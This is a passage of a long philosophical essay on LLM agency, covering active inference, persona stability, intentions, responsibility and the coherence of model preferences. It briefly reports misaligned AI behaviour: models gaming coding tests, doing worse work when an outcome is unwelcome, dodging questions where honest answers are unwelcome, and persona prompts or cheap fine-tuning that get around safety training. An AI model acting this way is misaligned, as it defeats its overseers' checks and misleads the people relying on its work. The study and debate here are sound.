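Here o is what the system observes and s is a possible state of the world. P(s) is the probability the system assigned to that state before the observation, and Q(s) is the probability it assigns now. The first term measures how far the new beliefs have moved from the old ones. The second is the average log probability of the observation under the new beliefs, which is higher when they explain the observation better. Free energy is therefore low when a small change in beliefs explains the observation well.

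Suppose Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that her kettle is full. She lifts it and it feels light, which would happen 10% of the time with a full kettle and 90% of the time with an empty one. If she doesn't change her mind, the first term is 0 and the free energy is 1.86. The lowest possible value is 1.35, which she reaches by using Bayes' rule to raise the probability of "empty" from 20% to 69%. If she instead becomes certain that the kettle is empty, the free energy is 1.71, because she has moved too far on one piece of evidence. Anna can also lower the free energy without changing her original belief, by filling the kettle. When she lifts it again and it feels heavy, that belief gives a free energy of 0.54.

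The lowest value in the first case, 1.35, is the surprisal of the light kettle, −ln 0.26. Pretraining reduces the surprisal of text, which is the main reason to think that active inference might apply to LLMs.

The formula doesn't explain why Anna would want a full kettle. An agent that only reduced its prediction errors might prefer a quiet place where nothing happens. Active inference deals with this through fixed priors, predictions the system can't revise. According to Kulveit, the brain permanently predicts a normal body temperature. When the body gets cold, the error remains until the person acts to get warm. Over the years, the person learns to expect to be wearing a jacket in cold weather, and this expectation then works like a goal.

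In the theory, a system chooses between plans by comparing a related quantity, expected free energy. This is lower for plans that should provide useful information or lead to observations the system prefers. Wen suggests combining this rule with an LLM that supplies knowledge of the world. In an invented example, an AI laboratory assistant sees an indicator turn yellow, a sign of unexpected acid. Measuring the acidity, then neutralising it carefully, scores 0.2, asking a human scores 0.4, and adding a base immediately scores 0.6, so the assistant chooses the first plan, which has the lowest score. Wen argues that engineers wouldn't need to design a reward for every hazard in such a system. But someone would still have to give it a preference for avoiding spills, and an enactivist would object to this preference for the same reason they would object to a reward.

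Kulveit says that neuroscientists largely accept that the brain predicts its input, but that active inference's further claim, that the same machinery controls action, is more controversial. He likes the theory but is unsure about attempts to extend it to all living things.

### Is the loop closed?

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that LLMs already fit active inference fairly well, apart from a weak loop between acting and perceiving. On their account, an LLM perceives during training, when it builds a model of its input. It acts when it produces text, because people publish the text, follow its advice or feed it into other software. But little information about the effects of these actions gets back into the model's training. The feedback is also slow, since developers at the time trained a new generation of LLMs only about once a year, while a person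 who moves her hand sees it move at once.

Kulveit and colleagues expected the loop between what models write and what they learn from to close in three ways. The slowest is for models to learn from internet text that earlier models wrote. Fine-tuning on conversations with users is faster, and continuous learning from those conversations is faster still. Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues think that living things understand the world in a fundamentally different way from language models because they learn about it by acting in it. Kulveit and colleagues disagree and think this difference may mostly disappear as the loop tightens.

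Tool use lets an LLM agent observe the effects of its actions while it is running. For example, an agent that edits a program and runs it sees the result within seconds. Filan makes a similar point about ordinary LLMs, which read every token they write. Kulveit agrees but replies that this experience doesn't update the model, and that most of a model's deep knowledge comes from pretraining, where it never acts. He speculates that a system that learns without acting may later have difficulty understanding cause and effect properly.

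Reinforcement learning with tools goes further because the model acts, sees the result, and has its weights updated in response. Kulveit and colleagues counted such training environments as a minimal version of the loop. Developers have since used them much more, so the loop is stronger than it was in 2023. It is still incomplete because developers build most of these environments and this training normally ends before release.

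Training on model-written text has only loosely closed the loop between a model's actions and what it learns about their effects. Months pass between a model's answer and the training of its successor, and the answer arrives mixed with text from people and from other companies' models. Kulveit mentions that LLMs from various developers often say they are ChatGPT, presumably because the internet is full of conversations with it. This shows that the output of LLMs reaches later models, but a model that mistakes itself for ChatGPT has learned about the effects of another system's actions rather than its own.

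Kulveit and colleagues predict that a tighter feedback loop between models' actions and their inputs will make them more self-aware. They compare a model without this loop to a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. To find herself on the screens, she could look for someone with her hair colour, but it would be quicker to wave and see who waves. This prediction is hard to test by asking models about themselves, because they can repeat convincing introspection from their training text. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore used behavioural tests inspired by animal research and found that LLMs have a limited ability to monitor and control their internal states. The results don't show whether feedback from the models' actions produced this ability.

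Another prediction is that models will pull the world toward what they already expect. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an earlier forum post based mostly on Kulveit's ideas, gives a harmless example. A model finds a good way to explain a formula, students repeat the explanation online, and the next model learns it from them. The post stresses that this can happen without the model wanting anything. If so, a closed loop is not enough for agency in the enactive sense, because an explanation can spread whether or not the model needs it to.

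### Can predictions become goals?

In active inference, anything like a desire requires a fixed prior, such as the brain's prediction about body temperature. Kulveit accepts that pretraining gives an LLM no equivalent, but he thinks post-training may partly supply one by fixing the model's expectations about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan objects that anyone can undo a large model's safety training for under $100, which suggests that these expectations are not firmly fixed. Kulveit agrees that humans are different, because a child builds her whole model of the world with the fixed priors already in place.

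Kulveit suggests that if the same machinery handles prediction and action, people should find it hard to separate what they expect from what they hope for. In the coin experiment from an earlier section, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to predict whichever result led to the more pleasant task. This supports Kulveit's suggestion, because it looks like the same confusion in an LLM. But it is only one experiment, and a model might favour the pleasant result simply because stories about helpful assistants tend to have pleasant outcomes.

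*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a forum post from July 2026, proposes a definition of goals that doesn't rely on rewards or bodily needs. Under this definition, a goal is an outcome that the system considers probable and believes depends on its own actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal for someone who expects to drink a glass of water, but "the sun will rise" is not, because it will happen whatever she does. The post acknowledges that this leaves out ambitions that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal. The definition also wrongly counts expected side effects as goals. Someone who orders a fourth glass of wine may fully expect that drinking it will give her a headache, but the headache is not her goal. To exclude side effects, the definition would need to include the agent's preferences, which in animals come from bodily needs.

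### Organisation and living matter

Functionalists think that something is a mind or an agent because of how its states relate to its inputs, its outputs and one another, whatever it is made of. Barandiaran and Almendros describe the version that fits LLMs best, on which thinking consists of drawing inferences from representations of the world. If you read that it will rain and you know what umbrellas are for, you take an umbrella. An LLM can draw the same inference, and although it can't pick up an umbrella, it can tell you to take yours. A functionalist sees no important difference between reading a forecast and receiving it as tokens. On this view, an LLM agent could qualify as an agent without any equivalent of hunger.

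Enactivists reply that this account describes the wrong kind of organisation. They require an organisation whose activity keeps that same organisation in existence. Drawing an inference about umbrellas does nothing to maintain the system that draws it. In a bacterium, by contrast, the processes that control behaviour also maintain the body, and the two can't be separated. Enactivists don't think that carbon has special powers, though, and Barandiaran and colleagues state that the organisation they require "is not restricted to living organisms".

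A functionalist could accept all this and propose a complete computer simulation of a bacterium, with a simulated membrane and simulated sugar. The simulated cell would stop if it failed to find food. An enactivist can reply that the computer would keep running even if the cell stopped, so the simulated metabolism never maintains the physical system that runs it. The functionalist may answer that the individual is the simulated cell, which does maintain itself within its own environment, and that real cells also depend on conditions they didn't create. The two sides then disagree about whether a pattern in software can count as a system that maintains itself, and comparing the bacterium with the shop agent can't settle that disagreement.

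Barandiaran and Almendros leave some room for functionalism. They say current LLMs may never meet strong requirements for agency, such as having a living body, but they don't rule out new forms of agency emerging in digital systems. On their view, whether this happens depends on how the processes are organised and how they interact with their surroundings.

### Parts that care

Late in his career, Dennett moved closer to the enactivists. He suggested that a genuine mind must consist of parts that themselves care in simpler ways. The talk abstract from AI & Humanity Lab traces the idea to the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Deacon starts from pairs of physical processes that would each soon run down alone, but that slow each other's decline when they occur together. More elaborate forms of purpose can develop from such pairs. Unlike a rock, which lasts because it is hard to break, these systems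 last because their parts keep working.

The abstract compares a company with a volunteer club. A company that replaces an employee goes on pursuing profit, but a club's aims shift when members join or leave, because those aims are a compromise between what its members care about. On this view, a genuine mind is like the club in that its goals are made up of its parts' goals.

Success at goals like these is also harder to fake. Someone could appear to meet a company's single aim by changing numbers in a spreadsheet, but he would have to fool each member of the club separately. Similarly, a sweetener can taste like sugar, but it doesn't fill the stomach or raise blood sugar as food does. A model that learns to pass coding tests without solving the problem is doing the equivalent of changing the spreadsheet.

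The speaker thinks LLMs may be what the philosopher Keith Frankish calls "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have a great deal of knowledge but no desires. Their parts, attention heads and feed-forward networks, do nothing to keep themselves in existence. A team of LLM agents with different instructions would look more like a club, because its joint aims could shift as members joined. But each member would still have only the thin kind of goal that is inadequate under the theory, so combining them wouldn't produce the missing care.

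The speaker admits, with some chagrin, that this supports the common intuition that AI systems can't have minds because they are "just programmed" and not alive. But the requirement concerns how the parts work together, so a machine could in principle meet it. Engineers would have to build the machine from components that each actively maintain themselves. Adding a goal, a memory file or more text to an LLM would not be enough.

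## Which entity is the agent, and can it keep a commitment?

A person normally has one body, one brain and one continuing memory, so if Anna promises on Monday to return a book, it is clear on Friday who has to return it. The corresponding parts of an LLM can be separated. One set of weights can run in thousands of conversations at once, and a file of notes can outlast the model that wrote it. Enactivists see this as one more reason to deny that there is an agent at all. Anyone who disagrees has to identify the agent, because a belief, a plan or a promise must belong to something.

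### Ten copies and a promise

Suppose a publisher uses an LLM agent, which signs its emails "Robin", to check the references in a ten-chapter book. The harness runs ten copies of the same model, one per chapter. Copy 7 writes to the author of chapter 7, promises to show her every change before the book goes to print, and records the promise in its notes. Halfway through the job, the publisher stops copy 7 and gives its notes to a newer model, which also signs as Robin and writes in the same friendly tone. The table shows how many agents there are on each view and who, if anyone, still owes the author something.

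| What counts as the agent | Number of agents | Who owes the author |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | 2: the old model and the newer one | The old model, which still runs the other nine copies |
| One running copy | 11: the ten originals and the replacement | Nobody, because copy 7 has stopped |
| The thread, in which one copy takes over another's conversation | 10, if passing on the notes is enough | The replacement, as a continuation of copy 7 |
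| The persona within one model | 2: Robin in each model | Robin in the old model |
| The persona wherever it appears | 1 | Robin |
| The whole system of models, harness, tools and files | 1 | The system |
| The group of copies | 1 group, with one member replaced | The group, if copy 7 could speak for it |

Several of these candidates come from a debate about where an LLM's mind would be, if it had one. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews that debate. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the weights because they define an abstract function, which doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. He also rejects the hardware, because a conversation may run on a server in New York for one reply and in Texas for the next, and a single chip serves many users at once. He prefers the thread, which lasts through a whole conversation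 even if the provider switches models partway.

Jonathan Birch thinks that no continuing mind lasts through a conversation, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one forward pass to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention provides far more connections. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after position 101, it draws on 64,000 links (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. Some of these numbers represent things like the planned rhyme "rabbit".

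This reply is weaker than it looks, because these numbers come from the KV cache, which contains no information beyond what is in the transcript and the weights. But Beckmann and Butlin's argument does show that a change of model destroys the old model's representations. If a newer model took over after the words "His hunger", it would compute its own representations from the text and might end the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit". For this reason they prefer the running copy to the thread as the agent. In the publisher's case, the replacement gets only notes, so it lacks whatever copy 7 was keeping track of but had not written down.

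Beckmann and Butlin also propose two views based on personas. On the first, a change of persona within a conversation replaces one mind with another. Their example is "Aura", Chalmers's name for a supposedly conscious character that some users draw out of an assistant over many exchanges. The obvious objection is the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain. People said he was "no longer Gage", but he was the same man with the same memories. Aura can likewise draw on everything the assistant represented earlier in the conversation.

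On the second view, a persona is a single mind wherever a given model runs it. This fits the reaction of a user who loses her account, gets the same model to produce the persona Aura again, and feels that she has found an old friend. However, two users could tell Aura opposite things in separate conversations, and one mind would then believe both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times, except that Aura's conflicting beliefs are held in separate conversations.

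Counting the persona as one agent across all models is much less plausible. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, points out that people can recognise a reply as typical of Claude without knowing what produced it, as a listener can recognise David Gilmour's guitar style in a solo by an imitator. Different systems can share a character, and a system's character can change. If sharing Robin's character were enough to make someone the same agent, an employee who imitated Robin's emails well would be bound by Robin's promises to the author.

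The right candidate may depend on why one is asking. The running copy and its context are the best guide to the next line of an email. The whole system is a better guide to whether the author will see the changes, since the files preserve the promise when the model changes. The group is a separate candidate only if the copies coordinate, for example by agreeing on one format for references. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) goes further and suggests that dividing the world into bounded agents is often just a convenience for human observers. But that convenience is hard to give up, because a court, or an author who never received the changes, still needs to know whom to address.

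### Simulators and role play

In 2022, a writer known as Janus proposed the simulator view, on which the model produces characters but is not itself any of them. The same weights can continue one text as a doctor and another as a conspiracy theorist, just as the same laws of physics govern surgeons and stones. Janus did not want to call the model a role-player either. A discussion of the forum post *llms cannot usefully be moral patients* quotes a passage about needing a word for "something that roleplays minus the implication that someone is behind the mask".

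In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues give a related account, comparing a chat assistant to a player in 20 questions who never settles on an object. Each answer only has to fit the earlier ones, so the set of possible objects shrinks as the game goes on. Similarly, at any point in a conversation, many characters fit what the assistant has written so far, and its next reply rules some of them out. On this account, copy 7 wrote what a character who makes promises would write, without making a promise itself or settling whether that character keeps them.

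Shanahan and colleagues avoided claiming that the characters exist as explicit representations inside the model, but the steering experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that models do represent some character traits explicitly. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from shallower roles. A model can play Charles Darwin convincingly while its internal representations of what is true remain largely the same. An assistant that is merely playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model pushed much deeper into the character does not. So when an assistant plays a role, something with its own values often remains behind the role, although it may just be another character.

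In the coin experiment described earlier, post-training affected what Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the user as well as for the Assistant. This raises a different difficulty, because a neutral simulator should not favour one character's preferences when it writes another's words. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* argues that pure simulators are unstable in any case, because once a simulator's outputs influence its later inputs, it tends to become a system that also acts on the world. This applies most clearly to LLM agents. If copy 7 deletes a reference while playing a careful editor, the reference is gone whether or not there is an agent behind the character.

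### How stable is the character?

A persona can be the agent only if it lasts long enough to do something. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in the internal activity of three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They had each model answer questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard, and also as its ordinary self. They then computed

Assistant Axis = average activity as the Assistant − average activity across the roles

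and measured where the model was along this axis as conversations went on. For each of four subjects, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, in which another AI system played the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on its previous position. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

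They could tighten the tether by capping, which changes a layer's activity h whenever it falls too low on the axis v:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

In this formula, h · v is the model's position on the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 3, the formula adds 2v, which brings it back to 5. If the position is above 5, nothing changes. With the best settings, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to get around safety training, with no loss on tests of ability.

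Beckmann and Butlin tested how a persona persists from one turn to the next. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had taken on a persona called Aura, then shifted the stored keys and values for its past replies slightly toward the default Assistant persona, without changing the text. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times with the original keys and values, and a "language model" all ten times with the edited ones. The model was therefore rebuilding its persona partly from stored traces of its earlier activity. This was a small preliminary experiment on one model, and recomputing the keys and values from the text would restore the originals.

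Agents work for much longer than 15 turns. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, used real coding sessions, the longest of which ran to thousands of steps. At various points they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and threw the copy away. An AI judge scored how far the answer fitted the usual assistant manner, from 0 to 3. The measure of drift was

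drift = score after meaningless filler of the same length − score after the real session

After one representative session, 17 of 23 models had drifted by at least 0.30 points. In a typical change, a model went from saying "I don't have preferences" to confidently voting for Python. Drift appeared early and did not keep growing. It also persisted through compaction, in which the program replaces earlier context with a summary. Across 169 compactions, the average change was only −0.03.

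The size of the effect is uncertain. All 23 models read a session that a Claude model had produced, so for most of them the test measured their reaction to another model's transcript. In the full set of 57 sessions, tested mainly on Claude Sonnet 5, average drift was 0.165, and five AI judges disagreed even about its direction. Drift also varied greatly between models. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between. Answers to direct questions about identity barely changed, so the drift was mainly in tone and in readiness to state preferences. An assistant that becomes more willing to say it likes Python may still check references the same way.

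Prompted characters show a similar pattern. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a questionnaire about symptoms. Scores typically varied by only 2% to 4% between separate conversations for five of the six models. But within a single conversation, the scores of four out of five models rose over nine neutral exchanges. A prompt can therefore recreate a character very reliably at the start of a conversation without keeping it stable as the conversation continues. Older models were less stable, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself.

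### Does a written plan work as an intention?

Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions settle what a person will do, which beliefs and desires can't. Anna may want to visit her mother on Saturday and to go to a concert that day. If she can do only one, she can still want both, but it would be irrational to intend both. Once she intends to visit her mother, she looks up trains and turns down invitations that would clash with the trip. She doesn't reconsider each time she sees a poster for the concert, though she would if her mother fell ill.

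Bratman thought people need intentions partly because they have too little time to keep deliberating and have to coordinate with others and with their own future selves. LLM agents have similar needs. Every token of deliberation costs money and takes up context, and ten copies working on one book have to settle on a reference format and keep to it.

Beckmann and Butlin think the "rabbit" representation has the essential functions of an intention. It falls well short of Bratman's standard, because it lasts for one line and nothing suggests that it resists reconsideration.

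A plan in the context can last much longer. Suppose copy 7 has written "send all changes to the author before marking the chapter as finished". Each forward pass can draw on this line, and the agent may use it to work out the next steps, such as finding the author's address. But a plan can be available without being settled. If the printer asks for the chapter an hour early, the model might treat the plan as one consideration to weigh against the printer's convenience, which would leave open whether to send the changes first.

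So whether the line works as an intention depends on how the weights make the model respond to it. A researcher could test this by giving an agent a minor reason to depart from its plan, such as the printer's request, and in another run a major one, such as news that the author has withdrawn her chapter. If the line works as an intention, the agent should keep to the plan in the first run and abandon it in the second. The researcher should also replace the plan with a note that lists the same step as one option among several. If the agent behaves the same way, recording the step as a decision made no difference.

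Even a plan that passes these tests is less secure than Anna's, because anyone who can edit the notes can change it. The plan can also pass to another model. The replacement for copy 7 is like an employee who inherits a colleague's diary. She can faithfully carry out the colleague's plan, but she didn't make the decision. This difference may matter less than it seems if Bratman's later work is right that plans help to make someone a single agent over time, by tying what she does now to what she decided before. The promise in the notes would then be part of what makes the system one agent before and after the change of model.

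### Endorsing one's own desires

Planning theory concerns what an agent has decided to do, whereas Harry Frankfurt asked in 1971 whether the agent endorses the desire it acts on. He imagined two drug addicts. One wants to resist his desire for the drug, so when he gives in, he feels defeated by something that isn't really him. The other doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt called him a wanton and thought he lacked something essential to being a person, namely second-order volitions, which are desires about which desire should lead to action.

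A chat assistant may tell a user that it is inclined to flatter people and would rather not. Frankfurt thought that how people come to endorse a desire is irrelevant to whether they endorse it, so it would not matter to him that developers trained the assistant to say this. But the assistant must have a preference about its own inclinations, and that preference must have some effect. If the assistant flatters just as much after making the statement, or if suppressing the internal state behind the statement changes nothing, the statement is not a real endorsement.

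It is also unclear whose endorsement it would be. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study that found a direction in a model's activity tracking how much the model prefers a task. In the ordinary assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and only weakly active for composing a phishing email. When the model takes on an "evil" persona, the direction becomes strongly active for phishing. The same weights might therefore support both an assistant that endorses honesty and a villain that endorses deceit. Frankfurt's theory could apply to each persona, but not to the weights as one agent with one set of endorsements.

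When a model had drifted from its usual assistant manner, Ding and colleagues could restore that manner with an exchange of about 78 tokens, which included a reminder that the model has no aesthetic preferences. A self-description that changes this easily is poor evidence of a settled attitude. Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt that a second-order desire is still a desire, so something must explain why it represents the agent's own view more than the first-order desire does. In Anna's case, one might point to how well it fits with the rest of her life. This answer is weaker for a chat assistant that starts each conversation afresh, because there is less for the desire to fit with.

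### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that LLMs can't be morally responsible because they can't commit themselves to anything. The argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality, meaning states that are about something for the agent itself, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
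3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. LLMs lack both of the features in step 2.
5. LLMs are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

We blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend, but not someone who hurts a friend during an epileptic seizure, because only the deception expresses a commitment. Keshet compares an LLM's words to a thermometer reading, which is about the temperature only for the people who read it. When a model gives different answers to the same prompt, the program has only drawn different tokens from a distribution, though this may look like choice. In Keshet's view, writing out several options first makes no difference, because the system then selects one by likelihood, consistency or an outside score, without endorsing it as its own conclusion.

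Compatibilists, who think free will is possible even if everything has a cause, can agree that a random draw is not a choice. But the draw may hardly matter. If copy 7 gives a 99.9% probability to continuing with the email to the author, almost everything of interest happened before the draw. The harness could also remove the draw by always taking the most probable token. If the system made choices with sampling, it presumably still makes them without it. Sampling therefore can't settle whether the system chooses, and Keshet's case has to rest on the two features in step 2.

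Keshet also states that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, where the model learns from answers it has sampled. This weakens the claim that the model's answers reflect only statistical regularities in human text, though it doesn't show that the model owns them.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose compatibilism Keshet addresses, hold that people are responsible when they act from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. A researcher could test responsiveness to reasons by telling copy 7 that the author has waived her right to see the changes, or that one of them would embarrass her, and checking whether its conduct adjusts sensibly. Its conduct should not change when the researcher alters only the contract's typeface. Fischer and Ravizza also require some response to moral reasons. Keshet denies that LLMs recognise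 reasons as reasons, but cites no such experiment.

Ownership is the stronger part of Keshet's case. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make a process their own by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets for other people's reactions. An LLM agent could write "I broke my promise, and I'm sorry" without seeing itself this way. Keshet notes that a model may insist in one context that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. People are inconsistent too, but a friend can confront Anna with what she said last week, whereas a copy of the model in one conversation normally cannot access what another copy wrote.

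The requirement of intrinsic intentionality is harder to assess. Dennett denied that even human thoughts have it, since he believed evolution gave them their meaning much as designers give meaning to a machine's states. Keshet replies that treating a system as if it had beliefs helps us predict it but doesn't make the beliefs meaningful to the system. Keshet may be right but stays neutral on what intrinsic intentionality ultimately consists of, so it is unclear what evidence would show that a system has it.

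Keshet concludes that responsibility remains with designers, deployers, users and institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* takes a similar position, using "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy but without presumed intentions or responsibility. A compatibilist could accept this for the publisher's agent for simpler reasons. If the book goes to print without the author seeing the changes, copy 7 is no longer there to be held responsible, and blaming the old model won't alter its weights. The replacement can read the notes and apologise, but only the publisher can stop the print run or pay for a corrected edition.

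## How consistently do language-model agents pursue goals?

Under consistent-choice theories, agency depends only on whether a system's choices fit together, not on its inner causes, body or promises. If the publisher's agent makes the printer wait on Monday but gives way to him on Tuesday in the same circumstances, it is hard to say what the agent is aiming at, whichever entity counts as the agent.

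### What coherent choice requires

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard version of this test in the 1940s. It covers preferences among lotteries, which lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
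- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.

An agent that satisfies all four acts as if it gave each outcome a number, its utility, and chose the lottery L with the highest expected utility:

U(L) = p₁U(o₁) + … + pₙU(oₙ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome oᵢ. The agent need not calculate any of this.

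The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a booking agent prefers a train ticket to a coach ticket, a coach ticket to a plane ticket, and a plane ticket to a train ticket, and will pay £1 for each swap it likes. It starts with the train ticket, which a trader swaps for the plane ticket, then the coach ticket, then the train ticket again. The agent now has its original ticket and £3 less, and after 100 rounds it has lost £300. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that the loss falls on whoever asked the model to act for them. An agent that looks ahead could refuse the first swap, so circular preferences create a risk of such losses but don't guarantee them.

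People violate the axioms too. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported an experiment, based on a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, in which they asked 72 people to choose between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Of these people, 82% chose the certain amount. They were also offered a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500, and 83% chose the larger prize. The second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both, which should make no difference according to the independence axiom. But if getting nothing has a utility of 0, the majority's first choice implies that 0.34 × U(2,400) is greater than 0.33 × U(2,500), and its second choice implies the opposite.

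People's choices aren't perfectly coherent, so if people are agents, agency can't require perfect coherence. Coherence isn't enough for agency either. The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function, if outcomes can include the whole history of what it does. A test of coherence is informative only when researchers decide in advance what counts as an outcome and the choices could have failed the test.

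### Rankings from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They put each pair in both orders and repeated the questions, then fitted a utility to each outcome with a mean μ and a variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The normal cumulative distribution function, Φ, converts the difference into a probability. If x has a mean of 1.2, the other option has a mean of 0.2, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time, because Φ(1) ≈ 0.84.

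Utility functions fitted the choices of more capable models better. Random choices would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices were circular in less than 1%. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's, which implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

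This last result depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries. It ranked some countries above others when it had to favour one side, but chose "No preference" in every comparison when they added that option. They also gave five models 180 survey questions, and reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between different countries' answers.

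The two findings about GPT-4o are compatible, although the two groups calculated its preferences differently. A model with no preference should choose at random or by position when forced to choose, and GPT-4o did neither. Its post-training may also have taught it to say that all lives are equal, regardless of its other dispositions. But a ranking that disappears as soon as the model can decline to give one is weak evidence of what the model would do when nobody asks it to rank anything.

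### Choices that cost something

Newer studies have examined whether these preferences affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first repeated the forced-choice method on seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. In blind comparisons, AI judges preferred the work with the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models had room to improve, because work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons with work written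 without one. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but their work got worse when an equally fictional sponsor promised to fund something harmful, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no sponsor.

People usually try harder when an outcome they care about depends on them. These models didn't, so their rankings lack one of the main effects of a desire. The rankings may have other effects. In an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, cited by Zhou and Ackerman, models' preferences predicted what they refused to do and what advice they gave about donations, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

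In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models made fewer circular choices (correlation −0.67). Part of this trend came from weaker models that tend to favour options in a certain position. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60. On professional tasks, the same kind of correction left a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues argue that circular choices are incoherent whatever their cause. They are right on a consistent-choice theory, but a habit of picking option A is not a conflict between goals.

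Developers probably didn't want many of these preferences. More capable models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. Models also avoided questions when the person asking wouldn't welcome an honest answer. Wang and colleagues couldn't test models before post-training, so they don't know which stage of training produced these preferences.

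In financial choices, models seem to rank options consistently but are less consistent in how strongly they prefer them. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The rankings were almost perfectly transitive, and every model avoided risk to some extent. But moving an option, or adding a third that was worse in every respect, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The effect of the third option violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model to a level of risk tolerance they had picked in advance. Its choices then matched the target closely, so they were coherent even though the researchers had chosen the preference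 behind them.

Preferences can also change between settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to direct questions with their choices in strategic games. In the control condition, the models' choices favoured their own payoff more than their answers predicted, and suggested less concern for other players and the environment.

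### Effort toward a given goal

Most LLM agents get their goal from the prompt, and they can fail to reach it because they lack the ability or because they don't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the measure

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

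In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. Everitt and colleagues recorded how accurately the model estimated a block's height when given only that task, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. Its goal-directedness is the share of the possible improvement over random towers that it achieves. If random towers average 15 cm and full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, a model that reaches 17 cm scores 2/3. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 by making full use of the skills it has.

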